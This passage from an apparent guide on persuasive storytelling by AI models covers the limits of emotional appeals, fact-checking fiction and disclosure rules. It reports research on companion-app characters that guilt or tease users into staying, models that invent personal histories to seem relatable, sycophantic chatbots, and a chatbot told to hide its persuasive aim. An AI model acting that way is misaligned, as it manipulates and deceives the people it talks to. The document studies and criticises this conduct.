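If the person requesting a story is its only reader, the assistant can usually just write it. A woman who asks for a story about losing a parent, soon after losing her own, may want to cry. The assistant shouldn't make the story cheerful just because she is grieving, but it should notice if she seems to be in danger. The user's age also matters. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. However, an assistant can adapt only to the user it is talking to. If a teacher requests a story for a class of ten-year-olds,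 the assistant won't know the readers' age unless the teacher mentions it.

When the commissioner and the reader are different people, the decision depends largely on whether the reader expects persuasion. Someone opening a letter from a charity is more guarded than someone reading a magazine story. The assistant can write persuasive fiction for readers who don't expect persuasion, as long as the sponsor's name appears with the story.

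The more harm a story could do, the more the assistant needs to know before writing it. If the story might cost a reader five pounds, the assistant can rely on the commissioner's word. It should not do so for a story meant to persuade cancer patients to refuse surgery, because a mistake could be fatal. The same applies to stories involving large gifts, loans, or legal rights that people can sign away only once. In such cases the assistant should have good evidence for the central claim before it writes anything moving, and decline if there is none.

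The fourth fact is whether the text aims at a known weakness. This is exploitation if the weakness merely makes it harder for someone to refuse, but not if it gives them a reason to act. Smokers should read a leaflet about smoking because they are addicted, and a letter about bereavement counselling may properly go to the recently widowed. The insurance letter, however, goes to bereaved parents because they will find it hard to think clearly. Jack exploited Jill's worry about the lay-offs in the same way.

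OpenAI's political rule is broader than this. It bars posts aimed at young people that emphasise their economic anxieties, even though those anxieties may well give them a reason to oppose a government. The company describes its approach as cautious. In another example, a 41-year-old father who leans towards one candidate asks the model to test his beliefs. The model may give him general arguments for the other candidate and neutral information on his interests, but not a case tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. This restriction is a real loss for an honest user. It seems justified in an election, but it would be harder to justify for a man who wants a story to help him stop drinking.

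The last fact to consider is the number of letters requested. A large order is risky because nobody will read every letter. If a charity orders 40,000 letters and one in a hundred contains an invented detail, 400 donors receive a falsehood that nobody at the charity has seen. Tailored letters can also contradict one another unnoticed, as when one donor is told that money is needed for a well and another that the same money will pay for a school. The persuasive power of personal details is not a good reason to refuse, since they added very little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. An assistant can accept a large order if every version draws on one approved set of facts, the variations concern things like length and past donations, and someone checks a random sample.

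The table applies these points to a few requests.

| Request | What matters most | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants a story about a dying dog, to read alone | The reader asked for the feeling | Write |
| A campaign wants the story about Dan | The fear is relevant, but the reader is someone else | Write, with the sponsor named and the facts checked |
| A charity wants a letter about a sick girl and gives only her name | The assistant would have to invent her illness | Ask whether she is real and what happened |
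| A shop wants 10,000 messages that mention each customer's divorce | Exploited weakness, at scale | Decline the divorce; offer a few general versions |
| A party wants a frightening story aimed at pensioners who live alone | Political targeting | Decline the targeting; offer a story for all voters |
| A clinic wants a story that turns patients from surgery to an unproven remedy | Irreversible harm | Decline; offer accurate information about the options |

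In three of these rows, the assistant declines something but still offers help. OpenAI recommends this when a user's goal is permissible but the means are forbidden. In its example, a user wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the model should help with the claim but not the forgery.

OpenAI tells its models never to question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. Honest users would resent such questions, and dishonest users could get past them by giving the right answer. The useful questions are those whose answers change the text, such as "When does the appeal close?", which any copywriter would ask. A charity with a real deadline will supply it. If the charity replies "no date, just make it sound urgent", the assistant knows that any deadline in the story would be false.

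Sometimes the assistant should just give its opinion. As Mowshowitz describes the new Model Spec, the model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked and then let the user decide. OpenAI's example is an angry email that someone may regret. A campaign might similarly want to know that its story will reach families of people killed on the road. But when a manipulative story would do serious harm, warning whoever commissioned it is not enough, because most of the harm falls on the reader, whereas the person who regrets an email is usually the one who sent it.

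### Characters who ask the reader to stay

In interactive fiction, the person who requests the story can also be its target. Users of companion apps choose a character and often want it to be affectionate, jealous or needy. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 user farewells on six popular companion apps and found that roughly four in ten drew a manipulative reply. Some characters made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret or a photograph the user would miss, and some wrote as though physically holding the user back.

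The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Because the researchers assigned the farewells at random, the longer stays can be attributed to the replies. The increase is smaller than the multiple suggests, since most people do very little after saying goodbye. The experiments also measured only single conversations, so they don't establish that begging characters make anyone dependent over months.

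Evidence on longer use is mixed. Other experiments by De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, at least briefly. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 ChatGPT users and found that people who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers had not assigned the amount of use at random, so lonely people may have used it more. There is a fair case for letting people have these characters, but much less reason to let the characters make it hard to end a conversation.

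OpenAI's rules of October 2025 forbid the model from forming any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships, and from escalating emotional closeness on its own initiative. If a user mentions feeling lonely tonight, the model may offer to talk, but it should not reply that the user is special and that their chats make it happy. This is a root rule, so developers building companion apps on OpenAI's models cannot switch it off. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) also refers to a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good.

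Yet a jealous lover in a good story will say the things that OpenAI forbids. The assistant should consider whether the lover's plea responds to an event in the story or to the user's attempt to leave the conversation. If the user's character boards a ship, the lover on the quay may weep and threaten to follow. But if the user types that it is one in the morning and they have work tomorrow, they have stepped out of the story, and a plea to stay would put pressure on the real person. The assistant should say goodnight, in character if it likes, and make it easy to return another day. A user who asks for a clingy character has agreed to clinging inside the plot, and perhaps to a sad goodbye, but not to being worn down at bedtime to raise a company's usage figures.

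Requests for payment need a stricter rule. A character who says she will be cold tonight unless the user buys her a coat for £4.99 is using an invented need to obtain real money. The user knows she is fictional, so this isn't a lie in the usual sense, but pity for her is no reason to think the coat is worth the price. The app should make its offer outside the story, as a shop would. An assistant instructed by a developer to have characters sell things should keep the sales pitch out of their dialogue and refuse to link affection to spending, particularly if the user seems young or lonely.

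### Who answers for the story

Writers have long argued over who is to blame for propaganda. The dispute over AI assistants is whether they should act like a word processor, which types whatever its owner wants, or like a copywriter, who can turn down a job.

One argument for leaving responsibility with the person who commissions a text is that, as OpenAI points out, a model rarely knows that person's full situation, their intentions or how they will use the text. A request for a cruel, manipulative letter may come from an abuser or from a novelist who needs one for a book. An assistant that refused to write persuasive lies could not help anyone write a character like Iago. OpenAI accepts a similar risk with people who say they own a shop and ask about common shoplifting methods. Some of them may be thieves, and the company treats this as misuse by humans, to be dealt with through their accounts.

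Refusals would also affect poorer groups more, since a large advertiser can hire a writer instead, while a tenants' group with no budget probably can't. And someone would have to choose which causes deserve help. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for a very large number of people. Its example is a business plan for a tobacco company, which the model should write without moralizing. Many people would find that hard to accept, but a company that refused to help any cause it disliked would have considerable political power.

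The opposing case is that the assistant, unlike a word processor, helps decide what the story says. It chooses the scene, details such as the cyclist's daughter, and the last line, often without instructions. A human ghostwriter who did the same for a swindler would share the blame. The assistant also does this for everyone who asks. Anthropic's constitution recommends imagining the whole range of people who might send the same message, since the model's way of answering it works as a policy. The assistant can then decide how to respond without knowing which of those people it is talking to. If a thousand people ask for a sad story about measles, nearly all of them are parents, teachers, writers or health workers, and refusing would be absurd. But hardly any of a thousand people asking for a letter that plays on a named neighbour's insecurities would have a purpose the neighbour would accept.

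Defenders of the commissioner can reply that the swindler will just go to another model. This is sometimes true, and it weakens the practical case for refusing when the text is easy to get elsewhere. The reply is weaker when the request is for 40,000 tailored letters, because there the assistant mainly contributes cheap labour. It would also excuse any human ghostwriter who took the job when another was available.

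Both sides can be partly right, because different people control different parts of a story. The commissioner knows the facts of the case, picks the audience and sends the text, and should be responsible for all three. The company that trained the model decides what the model adds without instructions. Suppose the charity's letter contains a false deadline. If the charity asked for it, the charity is mainly at fault, though the assistant should have written the letter without the deadline. If the model added it unasked, the company needs to fix the model, but the charity is still at fault for sending the letter without checking it.

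## Checking that the emotion fits the facts

An assistant writing the story about Dan has to decide how frightened readers should be. Using a phone while driving can kill, so some fear is reasonable. But the story could leave readers more afraid than the danger warrants, or afraid of the wrong thing. A writer can check for both faults by comparing the emotion a draft evokes with the facts behind it.

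### When an emotion fits

Fearing something means seeing it as dangerous, so fear fits a venomous snake but not a harmless spider. Guilt fits one's own wrongdoing, grief fits a loss, and anger fits a wrong someone has committed. Noggle's more general rule is that hope and joy suit someone who wants something to be true and believes it is true or likely, while fear and anger suit someone who wants it to be true but believes it is false or unlikely. In both cases, the belief should be true.

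This rule doesn't distinguish between unpleasant emotions. In Noggle's example, a picnic is cancelled because Mary has to pull out, which gives Peter a reason to be sad. Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make Peter angry with her instead, although she has done nothing wrong. A story about a death in hospital could similarly provoke anger at the nurse instead of grief. Grief fits the death, but anger fits only if the nurse was at fault.

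Guilt is harder to check because people disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. In a famine appeal, guilt fits the facts only if not giving is wrong. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued since 1972 that it often is, while many others regard such gifts as generous but optional. A writer who isn't prepared to defend Singer's view should probably appeal to pity instead.

An emotion can be the right kind for the situation but the wrong strength. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call these the emotion's shape and size in their 2000 paper *The Moralistic Fallacy*. Someone who is furious for a week about a late bus has an emotion of the right shape but the wrong size. The right amount of fear depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Dan's story describes the worst possible harm, but a single glance at a phone very rarely causes it. Dread would be too strong a response to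 one glance but much closer to appropriate for someone who glances every day for years, so the story should show that Dan has a habit.

Noggle admits that reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, or for hope or worry. Checking for fit will therefore catch only large mismatches. Whether pity can fit a fictional cyclist is an old puzzle, but people running a campaign don't need to solve it, because they care about how readers feel afterwards about real phones and real cyclists.

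### Fitting emotions can be poor guides

D'Arms and Jacobson's main point is that an emotion can fit the facts and still be bad to feel or act on. A joke at a funeral may be funny, even though it would be cruel to laugh.

Sympathy raises this problem for charities. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) recalls the case of "Baby Jessica", who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her more than $700,000. Their sympathy fitted her situation, but it was no guide to where the money would do the most good. A handout in one of the paper's experiments gave a figure of 10,000 children who would die in car accidents in the coming year. Giving $700,000 to each of those children would have taken $7 billion.

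The psychologist Paul Bloom made this objection in *Against Empathy* (2016), where he compares empathy to a spotlight that leaves everyone outside its beam in the dark. Small and colleagues suggest in partial reply that people might have kept the $700,000 if nobody had heard of Jessica. Giving that follows sympathy may be second best but still produce more aid than any other appeal would. Whether the reply works depends on what donors would otherwise have done with the money, which is hard to find out.

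A writer should also ask whether the requested action follows from the emotion. Pity for a sick girl is a reason to help children like her, but it isn't evidence that this particular charity helps them well. The letter has to provide that evidence separately.

### One victim or many

Many fundraisers believe that a story about one named child raises more money than any number of statistics, a pattern called the identifiable-victim effect. If they are right, a letter that puts the child's story in context will raise less than one that tells the story alone.

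Small and colleagues found that teaching people how emotional appeals affect them can make them less generous. They paid people on a university campus $5 for an unrelated survey and then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. In the first study, with 121 people, those who saw a picture and short description of a little girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read figures about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Other participants first read that people tend to react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 after the figures, so the lesson made giving more consistent mainly by reducing donations for the girl.

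In the third study, with 159 people, donations averaged $2.38 when people read only about the girl, $1.14 when they read only the figures, and $1.43 when they read both. Adding the figures cut donations for the girl by 40%. The researchers' explanation is that deliberate thought weakens sympathy. But in the first study, people who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the figures, which casts some doubt on this explanation.

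Later research has found little evidence of the effect itself. Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05. The entry *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's replication database lists one attempt to repeat the work of Small and colleagues, by Maier and colleagues in 2024. It failed, with an estimated effect of zero and an upper limit of about 0.3% of the variation. When Maier and colleagues also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's collection to account for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average correlation fell to 0.002.

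A related finding has also held up poorly. In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that people offered more to save one sick child with a name and a face than to save a group of eight. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, the number of children made no reliable difference, and neither did names and photographs. Participants in the repeat offered imaginary money, up to $5, so it may have missed a real difference among larger gifts. The repeat was still much larger than the original, which had about 120 participants.

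On this evidence, I would not expect a charity to lose much by adding honest figures to a child's story.

In the replication, people offered about $3 whether one child was dying or eight. A writer who wants readers to grasp the scale of a famine will therefore have to do more than state how many people are dying.

### How a true story misleads by selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may manipulate others even with purely accurate information, by choosing what to include. One of Noggle's examples is an appeal for a good cause that doesn't mention how much of the money goes on salaries and other overheads. A story has to leave out even more, because a plot usually has room for only one case.

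Suppose a magazine asks an assistant to write up the true story of Martin, an American driver who died in 2017. His car slid into a canal, his seat belt jammed, and he drowned. The assistant gets every detail right, and the reader's horror fits what happened to Martin. But because the only seat belt in the story kills someone, a reader might reasonably conclude that seat belts are about as likely to kill people as to save them.

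According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, an average of 384 people a year drowned in road accidents between 2004 and 2007, or about 1.3 per million Americans. Jammed belts like Martin's can account for only some of these deaths. For 2017, the agency estimated that seat belts saved 14,955 lives, or about 46 per million. Even if a belt had caused every drowning, belts would have saved more than thirty people for each person who drowned. The reader who thought the two risks were equal is wrong by at least that factor.

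Belts can also trap people in burning cars, but this doesn't justify the story, because the agency's estimate already accounts for deaths that belts cause. The estimate is based on how often belted and unbelted people die in similar crashes.

The assistant can keep Martin's death as terrible as it was in the first draft, with the water rising and his hands on the buckle, and then add: "Seat belts saved nearly 15,000 Americans that year. Martin was not one of them." The statistic puts the danger in proportion, and the sentence after it is at least as sad as anything in the first draft. The story could end with the small tool that cuts a jammed belt, which drivers can keep within reach. Readers' fear would then lead them to a sensible precaution, whereas the first draft might have led them to stop wearing a belt.

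The figure belongs at the most moving point of the story, where readers are paying attention, not in a note at the end. Even there it may not fully correct the impression, since a story in Strange and Leung's experiment influenced people who knew it was not typical.

### False facts that readers keep

Martin's story contains no false statements. When a story does contain one, readers often believe it afterward, even if they knew the correct fact before reading.

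In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) tested whether false claims in a story affect what readers believe about real life. They gave 28 students a 19-page story in which the characters discuss topics such as whether mental illness is contagious and whether seat belts save lives. Each student read true claims on half the topics and false claims on the rest. The false passage on seat belts, for example, mentioned people whose belts had stopped them escaping. The students then judged whether statements on these topics were true in everyday life. They were wrong 29.4% of the time after a false claim and 14.5% after a true one. Another 28 students, who had read an unrelated detective story, were also wrong about 14.5% of the time. The false claims had therefore about doubled readers' errors, and the true claims had not measurably reduced them.

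Other experiments plant single facts in stories, as Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) did with short stories in *Learning Facts From Fiction*. In a recent version, Houghton, Poirier and Klin (2022), in *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*, had 72 students read two stories containing a total of 24 facts. A character might hope to cross "the Pacific, the world's largest ocean", or the story might wrongly name the Atlantic or, in a neutral version, leave the ocean unnamed. The students then took a general knowledge test and were told to leave a question blank rather than guess. They gave the planted wrong answer 36.5% of the time after reading it and 4.6% of the time after the neutral version. Correct answers fell from 30.6% to 21.2%.

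Existing knowledge gave people little protection against errors in stories. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people repeated these errors even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence.

Readers are also more likely to repeat a story's errors when the narrator seems reliable. Houghton and colleagues described some narrators as studious people with excellent memories and others as careless or forgetful. Readers repeated 40.6% of the reliable narrators' errors and 32.3% of the unreliable ones'. In a second experiment, with 52 students and a narrator whose expertise was more prominent, the figures were 53.4% and 39.4%. An assistant writing a persuasive story will often choose a doctor or an experienced police officer to explain the facts, and readers are most likely to repeat the mistakes of such characters. Making the narrator careless or forgetful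 offers only limited protection, since readers still repeated many of the unreliable narrators' errors.

According to *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning students that stories contained errors did not make them rely on the stories any less. Writing the stories in simpler language, to leave readers more attention for spotting errors, didn't help either. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it.

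Correcting the text seems to work better. Rapp and colleagues asked another 28 students to correct any inaccurate facts in the kidnapping story. The gap between false and true claims shrank from 14.9 percentage points to 4.4. On average, students marked only about four of the eight false claims. They later misjudged 10.7% of the claims they had marked and 26.4% of those they had missed. Some of that difference may arise because people mark the errors they already know most about. The groups were also small, and the improvement over ordinary reading was statistically significant in only one of three analyses.

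Few people check facts as they read fiction, so a label warning that "some facts in this story may be inaccurate" would do little to help readers. The assistant should check the facts itself before anyone else sees the story.

### What fiction may invent

A story can still be fictional. Dan, his car and the cyclist can all be invented, because nobody will base a decision on whether they existed. *Memory of Fictional Information* points out that people can use remembered facts to plan and decide, whereas fiction lets them explore real ideas and social issues safely. A false statement in a story becomes a problem when readers could use it in real life if it were true.

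The writer can invent the name and past of the police officer in Dan's story, but her figure of 28 metres for a two-second glance has to be correct because readers may remember it when they drive. Similarly, a story can make up what dragons eat, but any paracetamol dose it gives for a toddler must be safe. Houghton and colleagues cite earlier work in which readers picked up fewer errors from stories with fantastic settings, perhaps because they kept better track of where the information came from. Realistic stories, which most campaigns want, need the most careful checking.

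Characters can still lie and make mistakes. The audience of *Othello* knows that Desdemona is faithful, even though Iago hints otherwise. If a character claims that seat belts kill more people than they save, the story also needs to correct the claim, preferably through someone readers trust. Houghton's results suggest that it is risky to leave readers to infer the truth from the character's general unreliability.

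Readers may also draw conclusions that no character states, such as that seat belts are dangerous, and the assistant should check those too. Presenting invented testimony as real is a different fault, because it deceives readers about what kind of text they are reading.

### Would the device persuade as well if the conclusion were false?

Gorin's idea that manipulation fails to track reasons suggests a check we can call the symmetry test. We take one device in the story and ask whether it would persuade readers equally well if the conclusion were false.

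Martin's struggle with the buckle fails the test. It would be just as frightening whether belts saved a million people a year or nobody, so it can't help a reader judge whether they save lives. The sentence about 15,000 lives does better, but only if the writer is honest, since a made-up number can be as convincing as a real one. We should therefore imagine a writer who sticks to the facts and ask whether they could still write the passage if the conclusion were false. An honest writer could describe a drowning whether or not belts save lives, but could cite the lives saved only if belts do save them.

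In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that comes close to this test. Each of 320 people made 20 judgements, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the predictions, while others also read the model's explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

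The explanations made people follow the AI more often, although the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral style. They did not make people more accurate. Reliance on the AI's wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on its right ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming, but we would expect this result from a device that fails the symmetry test, because a language model can write a fluent explanation for either answer.

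The explanations that Marusich and colleagues call narrative were prose rationales for a prediction, with no plot or characters to care about. A story might increase reliance more than these explanations did, or less. The extremely persuasive style seemed no more effective than the neutral one, so stronger language doesn't reliably produce a stronger effect.

The symmetry test is too strict to define manipulation, because most rhetoric fails it to some degree. A likeable hero, a clear sentence and a well-timed ending all help readers accept a false conclusion as much as a true one. If every device that failed the test counted as manipulation, writers would have to give up almost all of them, which would make even true stories dull.

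A more sensible use is to mark every device that fails and then consider what is left. In Dan's story, we would mark the cyclist's daughter and the silence after the crash, which would leave the 28 metres and the real danger of a habit that many drivers share. These are good reasons to put the phone away, and the marked passages help readers take them seriously. In the first draft about Martin, nothing relevant to whether to wear a seat belt would remain.

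## Deciding what readers are told about author and purpose

If the story about Dan passes the checks on its facts and its use of fear, the campaign still has to decide what to tell readers about it. Someone who picks it up in a waiting room may not know that Dan is fictional, that an AI wrote the story, that a road-safety campaign paid for it, or that the campaign hopes to change how people drive. A publisher can reveal any of these facts without the others. A charity's supporters, for example, usually know who is writing to them and why, but may wrongly assume that the child in the letter is real.

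### Which facts matter to manipulation

When readers treat a story's events as evidence, it matters whether those events happened. Readers of a novel know that the author made up the plot, expect the author to have opinions, and can usually work out what they are. Stating the moral on the first page would tell them little and spoil the book.

A fake testimonial misleads readers even when its moral is true. If an anti-smoking campaign publishes a letter from an invented widow, a reader who quits because of it is better off, but has still counted a made-up death as evidence and trusted a witness who doesn't exist.

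Being open about the purpose doesn't solve this problem. In October 1990, a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl, known publicly only as Nayirah, told members of the US Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die. She was clearly seeking help for Kuwait, but few people knew that her father was Kuwait's ambassador in Washington, or that a public relations firm had helped prepare her testimony for a group funded mostly by the Kuwaiti government. Amnesty International at first supported the story but later found no reliable evidence for it.

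Readers who know the sponsor's name know who chose the facts and can consider what the sponsor might have wanted to leave out. They can usually infer the purpose too, as when a road-safety campaign publishes a story about a crash to encourage safer driving. Concealing the sponsor counts against Dan's story on the hidden-influence test, and also on the trickery test if readers wrongly assume, for instance, that a magazine editor chose it on its merits.

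AI authorship seems the least important of the four facts. A two-second glance at a phone is equally dangerous whoever wrote the story. Readers who admired the prose as a person's work may still feel cheated, which is a fair complaint, but mostly about craft and companionship. AI authorship is relevant to manipulation when readers believe something false because they assume a person wrote the story, especially that the author lived through the events.

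### Testimony that nobody gave

When a mother writes "I lost my son", readers take her word as evidence that she had a son, that he died, and that she knows firsthand what this is like. Few of them will question a grieving parent. A language model that writes the same sentence under no real person's name has no son and no memory of losing one, so the sentence discourages questions without giving readers any evidence. In a novel, the sentence doesn't mislead readers because it belongs to a character.

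Models sometimes make such claims unasked. In *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), researchers had users describe a personal experience and invite the model to respond in kind. In about 40% of its turns, one reasoning model invented a past for itself, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. The rate was still 22% with a plain assistant prompt, so prompting doesn't fully explain the behavior.

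Several legitimate kinds of writing resemble invented testimony.

| Kind of text | What happened in real life | What readers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Invented testimony | Nothing the writer can point to | That it is fiction, before they read it |
| Composite | Each event happened, but to different people | That no single person lived through all of it |
| Reconstruction | The main events happened to one person | Which scenes, speech or thoughts the writer supplied |
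| Ghostwritten true account | The narrator lived through it and approved the text | Very little, because the narrator vouches for it |

Composites need more care than they seem to. If a writer gives one mother the worst day from each of five families, every event is true, but her family's suffering may be far from typical. The symmetry test helps here because a writer could assemble an equally terrible year from the records of a well-run hospital.

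Readers disagree about how much a composite story is worth. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) used AI to build stories from community members' real responses, then told readers about the AI. Some thought the perspectives were still valid, while others trusted the stories less. In a comparison group that learned its stories were not AI-generated, one reader called them more trustworthy "because they were written by parents". That reader was relying on the parents' word, which invented testimony falsely claims to offer.

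When the assistant ghostwrites an account, it works like any other ghostwriter. The mother tells it what happened, it writes the sentences, and she strikes out whatever is wrong. This works only if she reads the draft carefully. If the model adds a whispered last wish and she overlooks it, the account will contain invented testimony under her name.

A label that mentions only AI can leave out more important facts, such as whether the person in the story is real. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes an experiment in which 345 people read a fundraising appeal for a seriously ill girl. The fundraiser was either presented as human or identified as an AI, and told the girl's story in either the first or third person. People were more willing to give when the AI used the first person and when the human used the third. The researchers suggest that readers are suspicious of a human fundraiser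 who speaks as the child, but less so of an AI. The girl was fictional, which a donor could not learn from a label saying only that an AI was telling her story.

### How an AI label affects absorption and liking

Messingschlager and Appel (2022), in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, tested how believing that an AI wrote a story affects readers. People had written all the stories, and the text was the same whichever author the researchers named. In the first experiment, 325 German participants read one of two short scenes from everyday life, about a couple's last goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Before the story, they read either an explanation of creative AI or a line about a human author, "Mika J. Baker". Transportation, or absorption in the story, averaged 4.35 out of 7 with the supposed AI author and 4.91 with the human one (*d* = 0.45). Readers were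 about equally willing to share the story in both cases.

The second experiment used new stories and 489 Americans. For contemporary fiction, the penalty was the same size as before (*d* = 0.45). For science fiction, it was much smaller (*d* = 0.17) and just missed statistical significance, so a small penalty may exist there too. Messingschlager and Appel think that readers doubt whether an AI can write about a life it hasn't led, and doubt it less when the story is about robots, but they did not measure those doubts. Every reader was also given information about the author, so a human biography may have raised absorption as much as the AI label lowered it.

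Both experiments predate ChatGPT, but greater familiarity with AI did not quickly remove the penalty. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* summarises 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling people that AI had written a text lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, giving the AI human qualities and presenting the text as a collaboration, but none of these reliably reduced the penalty.

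Dan's story is contemporary fiction about grief and guilt, where the penalty seems largest. By the same rough calculation as for ChatGPT's stories, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations in absorption could weaken the story's effect on attitudes by at most 0.2 (0.45 × 0.44). But nobody measured beliefs in these experiments, and studies that measured them with other kinds of text mostly found that an AI label made little difference.

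### How disclosure affects persuasion

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a policy message written by GPT-4o and attributed it to an expert AI, a human policy expert or nobody. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the AI label raised it by 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones, and the data rule out the label reducing the effect by more than about 2 points. The AI label told most readers something new, since only 31% of people who saw no label guessed that an AI was the author, and more than nine in ten people believed the label they saw.

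The messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, whose strength doesn't depend on who presents them. Gallegos and colleagues expect an AI label to reduce persuasion more when the appeal is personal and human-sounding. Even with these messages, older participants were about 3 points less persuaded under the AI label than under the human one, which may interest charities whose donors are mostly retired.

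Disclosing a chatbot's purpose has had more effect than labeling it as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that was arguing for it. Attitudes moved 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with a prominent AI label, and only 6.3 when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included its aim and an order to conceal it. Those who saw the instructions counterargued more and thought worse of the campaign's methods.

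Naming the campaign would not necessarily halve the effect of Dan's story, because part of the drop may have been a reaction to the order to conceal, which an honest campaign would never give. The chatbot also argued the same way whatever people had read beforehand, so the disclosure may have weakened its good arguments as much as its bad ones.

Explicit warnings do not always work. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, found that warnings that a chatbot was sycophantic (too ready to agree with its users) slightly lowered trust in it but did not reduce its influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) had better results with an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation: people changed their beliefs less and trusted the AI's intentions much less.

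### An honest appeal can lose more than a dishonest one

Charities have a financial reason to keep quiet about using AI. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues tested fundraising letters written by people, by AI, or by one and edited by the other. All raised donations by similar amounts. Once donors learned that AI was involved, the increase disappeared, even for human letters that AI had only edited. *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026) found that people who learned that AI had designed an appeal were less willing to give and more likely to suspect manipulation. The effect shrank when the charity explained that AI kept its overheads down.

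The hypothetical disclosure test counts against the letter if donors would not give once they knew about the AI, even if every fact in it is true. Donors could have a good reason, since they may take a handwritten appeal as a sign that somebody cared enough to write it, or they may just dislike AI. The test is more useful for facts that bear on the decision, such as whether the child exists.

Labelling some texts can make others look more reliable than they are. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labelling AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe the false news claims that came with them. It also made people doubt true claims with labelled pictures and accept more false claims with human-made ones. Labelling AI-written stories would likewise make readers more likely to believe a fake testimonial written by a person.

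Labelling images as AI-generated also does little to protect a charity from criticism. The University of East Anglia reports a study of 171 AI-generated images used in charity campaigns, many of them showing children in poverty. The organisations faced a backlash even though captions identified 85% of the images as AI-generated. Much of the public seems to object to the use of invented children as well as to any concealment.

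### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's transparency rules (Article 50) have applied since 2 August 2026. They are separate from the Act's ban on harmful manipulation and much easier to break by accident. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain them, although only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

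AI providers must mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty does not cover standard editing, such as correcting grammar, or changes that do not substantially alter the meaning. According to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*, a voluntary code of practice asks for a watermark that readers will not notice in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

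Organisations that use AI have to add a visible label to a text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Fantasy novels don't need this label, and neither does most advertising copy, unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The Act's lighter rules for artistic and fictional works concern deep fakes (realistic but fake images, audio or video), so a text-only novel doesn't need them. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label what they make either.

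Dan's story is a borderline case. It is fiction, but it teaches the public about road safety, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* reads the guidelines as letting the informative side prevail in mixed content. The campaign can still leave out the label if a competent person reviews the substance and checks the facts, not just the spelling, and a named person or body takes editorial responsibility. The exception lapses if the AI makes a substantive change after the review, so a charity that approves one letter and then has a model tailor it for 40,000 donors could lose it. It is less clear whether letters to donors count as published. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

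For texts, Article 50 covers the involvement of AI, but it does not require anyone to disclose that a story's events are invented or who paid for it. Other EU rules partly fill this gap. Political advertisements must name their sponsors, and consumer law forbids traders from publishing false customer endorsements or paying for editorial coverage without saying so. These rules may not cover a charity that invents a grieving mother for an appeal, although the appeal would still be illegal if it amounted to fraud.

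### Before the story, after it, or on the cover

A label required by law must appear by the time readers first encounter the text. That point is also the best place to say that the events are fictional, because readers can then decide how to take them. Mentioning AI in the label makes readers somewhat less absorbed, but putting "a short story" under the title makes clear that the events are invented and hardly reduces absorption.

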